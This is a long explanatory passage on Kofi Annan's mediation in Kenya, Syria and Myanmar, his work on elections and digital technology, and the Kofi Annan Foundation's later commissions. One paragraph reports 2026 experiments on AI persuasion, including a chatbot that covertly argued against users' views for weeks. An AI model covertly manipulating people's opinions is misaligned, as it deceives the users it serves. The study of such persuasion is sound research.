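Several mediators had failed by the time John Kufuor, president of Ghana and chairman of the African Union, visited Nairobi in January. He persuaded both sides to accept a Panel of Eminent African Personalities, chaired by Annan, with Machel and Benjamin Mkapa, a former president of Tanzania, as the other members. In *The Prisoner of Peace*, an interview with the mediator Martin Griffiths, Annan described his mandate as almost one line long, "which is sometimes good".

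Annan used the freedom this gave him to insist on a single mediation process. Before leaving Geneva, he telephoned European governments and got them to agree to it. An infection then put him in hospital and delayed him by a week. Once in Nairobi, he persuaded a group of former African presidents to leave, because their presence might confuse Kenyans about who was speaking for whom. He told foreign ministers who wanted to visit to wait for his signal. The UN supplied staff but gave him no instructions.

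Annan had also decided early that rerunning the election would get more people killed, and that neither party could govern effectively without the other. Some of his foreign contacts disagreed and thought Kibaki should not be allowed to get away with it. Annan's judgement was reasonable given the killing, but it meant a president who might have lost would stay in office.

### The agenda and the power-sharing agreement

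On 24 January Annan brought Kibaki and Odinga together to shake hands in public. He thought them too hostile to negotiate directly, so each appointed a team, eventually of four people. The teams accepted an agenda of four items:

1. stopping the violence;
2. relieving the humanitarian crisis;
3. resolving the political crisis;
4. addressing long-term problems such as land, poverty, unemployment and impunity.

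They were to settle the first three items within four weeks and the fourth within a year. Annan wanted them to build confidence on matters where agreement was easy, and they issued statements on the first two by 4 February. He had promised churches, businesses and civic groups that he would publish every agreement immediately, so that they could keep pressing the politicians.

The third item was much harder. Kibaki's side said that he had won and that the ODM could go to court, while the ODM wanted a new election. The African Union recorded that the teams considered and rejected every alternative. A recount would take at least three months. Re-adding the tallies could not establish the true result where the original figures were unreliable. A new election needed electoral reforms that would take a year. The deadline for a court challenge had passed. The teams agreed instead that experts should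 investigate the election while the politicians looked for a settlement.

Annan told members of parliament on 12 February that he favoured a grand coalition. He then moved the talks to a lodge in Tsavo National Park, away from the press, where a German minister explained how his country's large parties had governed together. The teams agreed on a list of reforms but not on how to divide power. The ODM wanted an executive prime minister whose post the constitution would protect. Kibaki's side would accept a prime minister only if the president kept all his powers.

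On 26 February Annan suspended the talks and turned directly to Kibaki and Odinga. Two days later he, Mkapa and President Jakaya Kikwete of Tanzania, the new chairman of the African Union, met them for five hours without their negotiators. The two leaders signed the *Agreement on the Principles of Partnership of the Coalition Government* (2008) that afternoon.

The agreement created the post of prime minister, with authority to "coordinate and supervise" the government's work. Only a parliamentary vote of no confidence could remove the prime minister. The cabinet would reflect the parties' strength in parliament, and dismissing a coalition minister required the leaders' written consent. Kibaki remained president, and the ODM gave up its demand for a new election. In return, Kibaki agreed to protect the arrangement in the constitution, which his side had resisted.

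Annan had a good deal of leverage in these talks. Foreign governments backed him, and he could decide when to call on them. When some of them proposed sanctions, he said these might be necessary, "but not now". Kenyan business and civic groups wanted a settlement, and neither party could rule comfortably alone. Some negotiators thought he was dictatorial. He admitted in his memoir that he had felt the need to act alone, according to the Nation's *Kenya's 2008 mediation talks were Annan's most intensive intervention*.

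### What became of the reforms and prosecutions

On 4 March the parties agreed to review the constitution and to set up three inquiries, into the election, the violence and older injustices. Mzalendo (2008), a Kenyan site that follows parliament, lists these agreements in its record of the debate two weeks later. The election inquiry, led by the South African judge Johann Kriegler, concluded that nobody could tell who had won, which supported the decision not to attempt a recount.

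Annan kept returning to Kenya, and he and Machel went back in December 2009 to check on progress, according to the African Union Panel of Eminent African Personalities' *Statement from AU Panel of Eminent African Personalities* (2009). During a later quarrel within the coalition, the panel warned that the country could lose its gains on constitutional, land and electoral reform. Voters approved a new constitution in August 2010 that limited the president's powers and transferred money and responsibilities to 47 counties. The Kofi Annan Foundation's *The Kenya National Dialogue and Reconciliation* (2011) describes a meeting, partly behind closed doors, that the Foundation and the panel held in December 2010 to review the reforms.

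The prosecutions over the violence failed. The inquiry, led by the Kenyan judge Philip Waki, recommended a special tribunal in Kenya. It gave Annan a sealed envelope naming suspects, to pass to the International Criminal Court in The Hague if Kenya did not create the tribunal. The Kenya National Dialogue and Reconciliation's *Agreement for the Implementation of the Recommendations of the Commission of Inquiry* committed Kibaki and Odinga to carrying out the inquiry's recommendations, but parliament rejected the tribunal in February 2009. Annan handed over the envelope that July.

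The court later charged Uhuru Kenyatta, a Kibaki ally, and William Ruto, who had been one of the ODM's four negotiators under Annan. The two had been on opposite sides in 2007 but ran together in 2013 and became president and deputy president. Prosecutors dropped the case against Kenyatta in 2014, complaining of obstruction, and judges ended Ruto's in 2016. The court convicted nobody for the violence.

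The 2013 election passed without mass killing. In *Keeping the peace* (2013), Akpedonu, Lumsdaine and Sow partly credited constitutional and institutional reform. Local agreements also mattered. Two communities in Nakuru County that had fought after the 2007 vote made peace, and the county had its first peaceful election since 1992, according to the HD Centre's *From the Nakuru County peace accord (2010-2012) to lasting peace* (2023). The United States Institute of Peace's *Elections and Violent Conflict in Kenya* (2014) warns that preventing mass violence had not made the election free of violence or resolved the underlying grievances.

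Annan regarded Kenya as a case in which the responsibility to protect worked without soldiers. Weiss (2010), in *Halting atrocities in Kenya*, agreed that rapid international intervention had saved the country from disaster but asked whether the case was unique or a model for others, a question that Syria later put to a hard test.

### Syria: the six-point plan

Protests against Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, began in March 2011, and his forces fired on the protesters. By late February 2012, the UN estimated that more than 7,500 people had been killed, and army deserters and other rebels were fighting back. Russia and China had twice vetoed Security Council resolutions on Syria. On 23 February, Ban Ki-moon, Annan's successor as UN Secretary-General, and Nabil Elaraby, head of the Arab League, appointed Annan as their joint envoy.

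The joint appointment gave him standing with both organisations, but their members disagreed about whether Assad should stay in power. The Arab League had called on Assad to hand power to his deputy. Russia, which supplied him with weapons, rejected any demand that he step down.

Annan took a six-point plan to Damascus in March. It committed the government to:

1. work with him on a political process led by Syrians;
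2. stop moving troops towards towns, stop using heavy weapons in them and begin pulling back, as part of a ceasefire by all sides under UN supervision;
3. allow a daily two-hour pause in the fighting for relief;
4. release people whom it had detained arbitrarily;
5. let journalists move freely;
6. respect peaceful protest.

Russia and China could support the plan because it did not require Assad to leave. The Council endorsed it on 21 March, and the Syrian government accepted it within a week.

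The army was to finish withdrawing from towns by 10 April, and all sides were to stop firing two days later. Violence fell on 12 April, but the army left many of its troops and tanks in place. The Council authorised 30 unarmed observers and then, on 21 April, a mission of up to 300. The observers could report violations but not prevent them. On 25 May attackers killed 108 people, 49 of them children, in the Houla area. UN investigators later held government forces and allied militiamen responsible. The head of the mission suspended patrols on 16 June because of the danger.

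### The Geneva communiqué and Annan's resignation

Annan then tried to get outside powers to agree on a political settlement. On 30 June he chaired a meeting in Geneva of the five permanent members and several regional governments. Iran and Saudi Arabia, which supported opposite sides, did not attend, nor did the Syrians. The communiqué called for a transitional governing body with full executive powers. It would be formed "on the basis of mutual consent" and could include members of both the government and the opposition.

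Hillary Clinton, the American secretary of state, took this to exclude Assad, because the opposition would never consent to him. Her Russian counterpart, Sergei Lavrov, pointed out that the text excluded no one. The wording had made agreement possible in Geneva by leaving the main dispute unresolved. On 19 July Russia and China vetoed a Western resolution that threatened sanctions if the government did not withdraw its heavy weapons.

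Annan announced on 2 August that he would leave at the end of the month. He blamed the growing militarisation of the conflict and the Council's disunity, and said an envoy could not want peace more than the warring parties or the Council did. Babbitt (2014), in *Mediation and the Prevention of Mass Atrocities*, also attributed Annan's resignation to frustration at the lack of international support. His successor, the Algerian diplomat Lakhdar Brahimi, resigned in 2014.

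Critics in the Syrian opposition and in Washington argued that the plan had given the government time to go on killing. The Republican senator John McCain thought diplomacy would fail as long as Assad believed he could win the war. Annan replied by asking whether the fault lay in the plan or in the failure to carry it out, and what his critics would do instead.

The critics were right that Assad faced no consequences for breaking his promises, and the observers' presence made the plan look more viable than it was. But those who said it wasted time assumed that governments would otherwise have acted. No Western power was ready to intervene, and the plan did not stop outsiders from arming either side.

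In Kenya, Annan had been able to hold back foreign pressure until he needed it, but in Syria he asked for united pressure and never got it. *Book Review*, from the South African conflict resolution institute ACCORD, likewise contrasts international support for the Kenyan process with the competing interests that ruined the Syrian one. Kibaki and Odinga also needed each other to govern, while Assad and the rebels both still hoped to win.

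### Myanmar: the Rakhine commission

When The Elders launched in 2007, the group left an empty chair for Aung San Suu Kyi, then a political prisoner in Myanmar. By April 2016 she led the country's civilian government as State Counsellor, and in May she asked Annan to lead a commission on Rakhine, a poor western state with a Buddhist majority. Violence there in 2012 had forced well over 100,000 people, nearly all Muslims, into camps. Most of the state's Muslims call themselves Rohingya and have no citizenship.

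Suu Kyi's office and the Foundation set up the Advisory Commission on Rakhine State together, though some accounts call it a UN commission. The commission's members described it in *Towards a Peaceful, Fair and Prosperous Future for the People of Rakhine* (2017), their final report, as "essentially a national mechanism" that the government had established and that reported to the national authorities. The UN's part was to welcome the result, as UN News' *Myanmar* (2017) shows.

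Suu Kyi had wanted Annan to be the only foreigner on the commission, but he and the Foundation insisted on two more, so it had six members from Myanmar and three from abroad. According to the Kofi Annan Foundation's review of the project, *Advisory Commission on Rakhine State* (2018), the national members included two ethnic Rakhines and two Muslims but no Rohingya. At Suu Kyi's request, the commission avoided both the word "Rohingya" and "Bengali", a label many in Myanmar use to suggest that the Rohingya are foreigners. It had no mandate to investigate particular human rights abuses.

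Rakhine's state parliament boycotted the commission. A motion to abolish the commission failed in the national parliament, though all the army-appointed lawmakers supported the motion. Suu Kyi's government was not a wholly reliable sponsor either. The Kofi Annan Foundation cites a July 2017 news report in which her spokesman, Zaw Htay, called the commission a "shield" for the government.

The members nevertheless held 155 meetings with about 1,100 people. In October 2016, a month after they began, a Rohingya armed group attacked border police posts, and the army's response drove some 74,000 people into Bangladesh. The commission's interim report, published in March 2017, called for access for aid workers and journalists and an independent investigation of alleged abuses. The government accepted most of the report but carried out only a handful of its recommendations over the next five months.

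### The final report and the expulsions

The final report of 24 August 2017 contained 88 recommendations. The most important concerned citizenship. The authorities had recognised as citizens only about 4,000 of the roughly one million stateless Muslims in Rakhine State. The commission asked the government to speed up that process and to review the 1982 citizenship law, including its link between citizenship and ethnicity. It called for freedom of movement for everyone there, regardless of citizenship, and for a plan to close the camps, which still held about 120,000 people. It also repeated its demand for an independent investigation and proposed appointing a minister to oversee the implementation of the recommendations.

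The commission was bolder than many had expected given its membership. Suu Kyi endorsed the report the same day, but the government warned that changing the citizenship law would be difficult in the political climate, as Annan (2017) told Council members that October in *UNSC Briefing on the Advisory Commission on Rakhine State*. The army's commander, Min Aung Hlaing, complained of "flaws and shortcomings", and his officers objected to a passage on the army's autonomy within the government.

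About eight hours after the launch, the same armed group, now calling itself the Arakan Rohingya Salvation Army, attacked around 30 security posts. The army and armed Rakhine villagers responded with a campaign against the Muslim population. Satellite images showed destruction in at least 354 villages, and the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières estimated that at least 6,700 people had died violently in the first month. By February 2018, 688,000 people had fled to Bangladesh. The UN's human rights chief called the campaign a "textbook example of ethnic cleansing", which Suu Kyi denied.

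Annan urged the Security Council to press Myanmar to take the refugees back, according to DW's *Ex-UN chief Annan pushes for Rohingya return* (2017). He argued that the recommendations could still serve as a framework for peace. In its *Statement by the President of the Security Council* (2017), issued that November, the Council welcomed the government's promise to carry out the recommendations but set no penalty for failing to do so.

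In its review, the Foundation judged that the commission had done its job and reported that nearly everyone interviewed thought the commission's contribution vital. That verdict deserves some caution because the review's author, Andreas Indregard, had run the commission's secretariat, and the interviewees included commissioners and Foundation staff. The review also did not assess whether the government had implemented the recommendations. Bill Richardson, a former American diplomat, resigned in January 2018 from the board advising on implementation and called the board a whitewash.

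Annan had less leverage in Myanmar than in Kenya or Syria, where he could at least bargain with people who controlled some of those doing the killing. His agreement in Myanmar was with Suu Kyi, who had no authority over the army under the 2008 constitution. He met Min Aung Hlaing on each of his three visits but had nothing to offer or threaten him with. Few refugees had returned by February 2021, when Min Aung Hlaing overthrew Suu Kyi's government and imprisoned her.

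## Elections and digital technology

As Secretary-General, Annan had treated digital technology mainly as something that poor countries lacked. In the Millennium Report of 2000, he announced the United Nations Information Technology Service, whose volunteers would help people and institutions in developing countries use computers and the Internet. The UN's volunteer programme, UNV, managed the service. According to *United Nations Information Technology Service (UNITeS)*, a retrospective on the scheme, it ended in February 2005.

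In November 2001, Annan launched the Information and Communication Technologies Task Force, through which governments, companies, charities and UN agencies were to find money for projects. He wanted it to build "digital bridges" to the billions of people in extreme poverty, according to *UN launches information technology venture to build 'digital bridges' to world's poor* (UN News, 2001).

The UN then held a World Summit on the Information Society in two parts, in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. In his Geneva speech, *Secretary-General's address to the World Summit on the Information Society*, Annan called the digital divide "several gaps in one". Poor countries lacked cables and computers, nearly 70 per cent of websites were in English, women had less access than men, and online commerce was leaving some countries behind.

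By the time of the Tunis meeting, governments were quarrelling over American oversight of the Internet. Annan (2005) said in *Secretary-General's remarks to the opening plenary meeting of the World Summit* that the UN had no wish to "take over" or police the Internet, and he described freedom as the lifeblood of the information society. The government of his host, President Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, censored websites and jailed people for what they wrote online.

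These initiatives probably did less to spread access than the telephone companies did. Annan remained optimistic for another decade. In *How technology can improve the state of the world*, a 2015 speech at MIT, he suggested that electronic voter registration and counting could reduce suspicion in countries with a record of fraud. He also warned that without rules to prevent the abuse of big data, people's privacy and even their liberty would be in danger.

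### The 2012 commission on elections

Annan's interest in elections owed much to Kenya, where he mediated in 2008 after a disputed vote count set off violence. In 2010 the Kofi Annan Foundation and International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, set up the Global Commission on Elections, Democracy and Security, according to the Foundation's *Deepening Democracy*. The commission reported in September 2012.

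The Global Commission on Elections, Democracy and Security defined an election with integrity as one that has equal and universal suffrage and that officials run professionally, impartially and transparently. All but 11 countries had held national elections since 2000, but some were deeply flawed. The commission's *Global Spread of Democracy Risks Being Undermined by Weak Electoral Processes* (2012) named unrestrained campaign finance as one of five major challenges. According to the Kofi Annan Foundation's *Global Commission on Elections, Democracy & Security*, the commission described electoral integrity as at root "a political problem". Good institutions were of little use if politicians would not respect the independence of judges and election officials.

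The commission also relied on the political scientist Robert Dahl's idea of mutual security. Losers accept defeat if they expect to be free to organise and run again, and winners accept limits if they expect to lose one day. Without that confidence, each side has a reason to cheat or fight, because a single defeat may shut it out of power permanently.

From 2013 Annan pursued this work through the Electoral Integrity Initiative, a network of experts and former leaders who tried to prevent election crises. Its best-known case was Nigeria, where violence around the 2011 election had killed more than 800 people. In January 2015 Annan witnessed the Abuja Accord, in which the presidential candidates promised not to incite religious or ethnic violence. The two main contenders renewed the promise two days before the vote. The incumbent, Goodluck Jonathan, lost and conceded. A later Foundation commission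 called the accord a clear success, though it is hard to separate the accord's effect from that of Jonathan's own decision to concede.

### The Munich speech

In February 2018 Annan gave a speech on technology and democracy at the Technical University of Munich, during the city's annual security conference. He published a shorter version through Project Syndicate, which distributes opinion articles to newspapers. He admitted that the problems he raised had not been "on the radar screen" five years earlier, when his Electoral Integrity Initiative began.

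Annan (2018) started with the hopes of the early 2010s. Protesters had used Twitter and Facebook against the governments of Iran (2009), several Arab countries (2011) and Ukraine (2013). He thought most of those uprisings failed for lack of political leadership. Authoritarian governments then learned to use the same tools, first at home and then abroad. He cited Facebook's estimate that Russian content had reached 126 million Americans around the 2016 election. But he also recalled Russia's complaints about Western meddling in Ukraine and Georgia, and a study that counted 117 elections in which Russia or the United States had intervened, mostly during the Cold War.

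Annan was as concerned about doubt as about interference. Where facts are missing, he said, "the mere possibility of manipulation" feeds conspiracy theories and weakens faith in elections. One of his examples was Kenya's 2017 election, after which the opposition alleged that hackers had altered the results on the electoral commission's servers. Nobody proved the allegation, but Kenya's Supreme Court annulled the presidential vote, partly because the commission would not open its servers fully to inspection.

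Annan also blamed social media for harm that did not involve a foreign enemy. He said they sorted users into "echo chambers" of like-minded people, which fostered polarisation and made it harder for leaders to compromise.

He looked for a remedy in the history of printing, radio and television, which governments had all eventually regulated. He suggested putting social media under the same rules on transparency, accountability and tax. An American bill, the Honest Ads Act, would have extended broadcasters' disclosure rules to online political advertising. A new German law required companies to remove unlawful posts, within 24 hours in clear cases, or face fines of up to €50 million.

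Annan doubted that national laws would be enough, because small and poor countries could not resist technology companies and much of the data lay outside the countries that wanted to regulate it. He thought international rules might be necessary, but asked whether governments with very different politics could agree on what the limits should be. He also warned open societies against overreacting and damaging free speech.

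He preferred to work with the companies. He reasoned that because so few of them dominated the market, persuading those few would achieve a lot. He had taken the same approach with the Global Compact in 1999, and it had the same weakness, since a company can stop cooperating when doing so costs it money. In the article he announced a new commission that would include "the masterminds of social media and information technology".

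### What Annan said about artificial intelligence

Near the end of the speech, Annan discussed the personal data that phones and watches collect. He said that this data, "coupled with the rapid advances in artificial intelligence", meant that George Orwell's *1984* "may no longer be a work of fiction". He asked who would own the data, whether its use would require consent, and who would be accountable. He added that some authoritarian governments were already using such tools to control their populations on a new scale.

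Annan's only public comments on artificial intelligence appear to be that sentence and a version of it in the summary above the Project Syndicate article. The body of the article refers only to "digital advances", and the MIT speech does not mention AI. He was talking about surveillance and about manipulation through personal data, and he did not discuss machines that write or argue.

Experiments published in 2026 give his fear of manipulation mixed support. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. But in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026), a chatbot that covertly argued against users' opinions for eight weeks shifted those opinions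 by about 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation shifted them by 21 points.

### The digital commission

Annan convened the Kofi Annan Commission on Elections and Democracy in the Digital Age but died in Switzerland on 18 August 2018, aged 80, before it started work. The Foundation launched it in January 2019 under Laura Chinchilla, a former president of Costa Rica, with the former Belgian prime minister Yves Leterme as vice-chair. Stephen Stedman, a political scientist at Stanford University, supervised the research and helped draft the report.

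The other members included two more former presidents, Ernesto Zedillo of Mexico and Toomas Hendrik Ilves of Estonia. Alex Stamos had been Facebook's chief security officer, and Megan Smith had been a Google executive before she became chief technology officer of the United States. Nate Persily, a Stanford law professor, was working with Facebook on a project to give researchers access to the company's data.

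Annan had asked the commission to look beyond Europe and the United States. Its members consulted experts and officials in Brazil, Mexico, Kenya, Côte d'Ivoire, South Africa and India, and met the European Commission and the Internet companies. They published their report in January 2020 and presented it at the Munich conference the next month, two years after Annan's speech.

The Kofi Annan Commission's *Protecting Electoral Integrity in the Digital Age* (2020) qualified Annan's view of political polarisation, concluding that social media intensify it but did not cause it on a large scale. In the United States, for example, polarisation had been rising since the 1970s, and partisan radio and cable television had fed it long before Facebook existed. The evidence on echo chambers was inconclusive. Some studies found that social media expose people to a wider range of opinion than traditional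 news does, because users see posts from colleagues and distant relatives as well as friends. Studies reached conflicting conclusions on whether YouTube's recommendations push viewers towards extreme videos.

The trend began too early for social media to have started it, but the timing does not show how much social media have added to it since. The members said they could not settle such questions while the companies withheld the data.

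They also found less disinformation than many people assumed, though the amount varied by country and platform. One study estimated that the average American adult saw and remembered one fake news article before the 2016 election. During Brazil's 2018 election, only 1.2 per cent of the political content shared on Twitter was "junk news". But on WhatsApp, which 90 per cent of Brazilian Internet users had, only four of the 50 most shared images in public groups contained accurate information.

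The commission thought the worst danger was to mutual security. Even without changing any votes, hate speech and organised disinformation can persuade each party's supporters that the other side will never give up power. The most exposed countries are those that are already polarised, with little trust and partisan news media. These include many newer democracies in Africa, Asia and Latin America. The commission's view fits Annan's point about doubt and explains more clearly than he did why doubt is dangerous.

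### The recommendations and the question of funding

Several of the commission's 13 recommendations dealt with political advertising. Online advertisers can send different, even contradictory, messages to small groups of voters without anyone else noticing. The commission therefore asked governments to:

- define political advertising in law;
- make platforms publish each advertisement, its price, the buyer's real identity and the criteria for targeting it;
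- set a minimum audience size;
- stop digital political advertising for at least 48 hours before an election.

It also wanted governments to force the large platforms to share data with certified academic institutions while protecting users' privacy. To help countries whose election authorities faced hacking, it proposed standing teams of cybersecurity specialists, based at the UN or another international body, who could go at once to any country that asked.

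The members shared Annan's caution on hate speech. They noted that the German law gave companies a reason to delete lawful posts, and that Russia and Venezuela had imitated it.

Facebook and Twitter helped fund the commission's work, along with the Austrian government, the Open Society Foundation, the United Nations Foundation and the American investor William Draper. The Kofi Annan Foundation's *The Kofi Annan Commission on Elections and Democracy in the Digital Age* states that the funders had no say in the findings and that none of them sat on the commission. Governments provided most of the 2012 commission's funding, and a private donor and the Foundation also contributed, according to the Global Commission on Elections, Democracy and Security's *Deepening democracy*.

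The conflict of interest was real, since Facebook had an interest in a finding that it had not caused polarisation, and one of its former executives was a co-author. The members described how platforms' algorithms favour emotional content because it holds users' attention and sells advertising, but none of their recommendations would have required the companies to change that design. They also left out tax, which Annan had raised.

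But they accused the platforms of denying evidence of harm and running smear campaigns against critics, and they recommended fines for companies that failed to label automated accounts. In the Freeman Spogli Institute's 2020 interview *Stanford Experts Publish Recommendations to Safeguard Democratic Elections Around the World*, Stedman also attacked Facebook's decision to let politicians buy advertisements containing lies, and said researchers on Persily's project had lost patience with the company's slow release of data. There is no sign that the funders changed the findings. But Facebook was paying for a study of its effects on democracy while it held much of the evidence, so a ban on funders from the industry would have been wiser.

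### Advertising and data since 2020

The European Union has come closest to adopting the advertising proposals. Its regulation on political advertising, which has applied in full since 10 October 2025, defines such advertising and requires a notice with each advertisement. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, publishers must keep these notices for seven years, and advertisers may use personal data to target people only if those people have given separate, explicit consent. Open Terms Archive's *Political Advertising After the TTPA* describes the law as replacing a decade of voluntary disclosure that had never produced consistent results.

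The two largest sellers of online advertising stopped carrying political advertisements in the EU. Google announced its decision in November 2024, and Meta, Facebook's parent company, followed in July 2025, according to Liberties' *Hungary's Online Political Advertising Market in Transition* (2025). Meta's *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025) blames the new law and notes that candidates can still post and debate on Meta's platforms without paying. Google also deleted seven years of records of European political advertisements, which AlgoSoc's *What data reveals about Meta and Google's political ad ban* (2025) calls a blow to transparency. The European Commission has since opened a pilot version of a public repository.

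The digital commission had asked for disclosure rather than a ban. It had pointed out that online advertisements are cheap and help candidates who cannot afford television, so the withdrawal may hurt those candidates most. The withdrawal also shows the limits of Annan's hope that the companies would cooperate, since they chose to give up the business when cooperation became compulsory.

Access to social media data got worse before it improved. Twitter, by then owned by Elon Musk, ended free access for researchers in 2023. In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and academics had used to see what was spreading on Facebook, and offered a replacement that most news organisations could not use.

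The EU's Digital Services Act now requires the largest platforms to give approved researchers access to their data, and since October 2025 this has included data that the public cannot see. In December 2025 the European Commission fined Musk's company, now called X, €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. The access requirement is close to what the digital commission recommended, but it covers only research into risks within the EU, so it does little for the countries that Annan and the commission thought most vulnerable.

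### The Foundation today

The Foundation remains small, spending 3.4 million Swiss francs in 2025, according to its annual report, *Standing Firm in Fractured Times* (Ingold, 2026). It spent 58 per cent of this on work with young people on peace and 28 per cent on elections and democracy. Charitable foundations supplied two-thirds of its income and governments most of the rest, and the report lists no social media company among its funders. Elhadj As Sy, a former head of the international Red Cross federation, chairs the board. Kojo Annan, whose work for Cotecna had caused his father much trouble in 2005, joined the board in 2025.

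The digital commission called for an index to show which elections most needed monitoring for interference and disinformation. The Foundation continues this idea in the Electoral Vulnerability Index, which it publishes with the firm UpSight, though the index predicts election violence rather than online manipulation. The 2025–2026 edition added written analyses of ten high-risk countries.

The Foundation also helps run Digitalise Youth, a project that began in January 2025 in 14 countries in and around the Sahel. It trains young activists and journalists to protect themselves from surveillance and recognise disinformation, and was due to move on to campaigning over digital rights laws in its second year. The Foundation has done little on artificial intelligence beyond discussion. It brought nearly 30 experts together in Geneva in November 2024 to talk about AI and democracy, and published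 a briefing paper on the subject.

The Kofi Annan Foundation still sets up commissions as Annan did. The latest, on food security, made ten recommendations in 2025. An outside evaluation found that such commissions need a way to keep governments and others engaged after they finish, or their proposals may not be acted on.

The Kofi Annan Foundation's *2025-2029 Strategic Framework* (2026) commits it to training ethical leaders, reviving democratic institutions and strengthening international cooperation. In 2026 the foundation announced that Sibi Lawson-Marriott, who manages child protection grants at a large charity, had joined its board. It also published a first progress report on a project against violent extremism in Uganda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. It supports a coalition that wants governments to hold a conference by 2030 to revise the UN Charter, two decades after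 Annan failed to get them to enlarge the Security Council.
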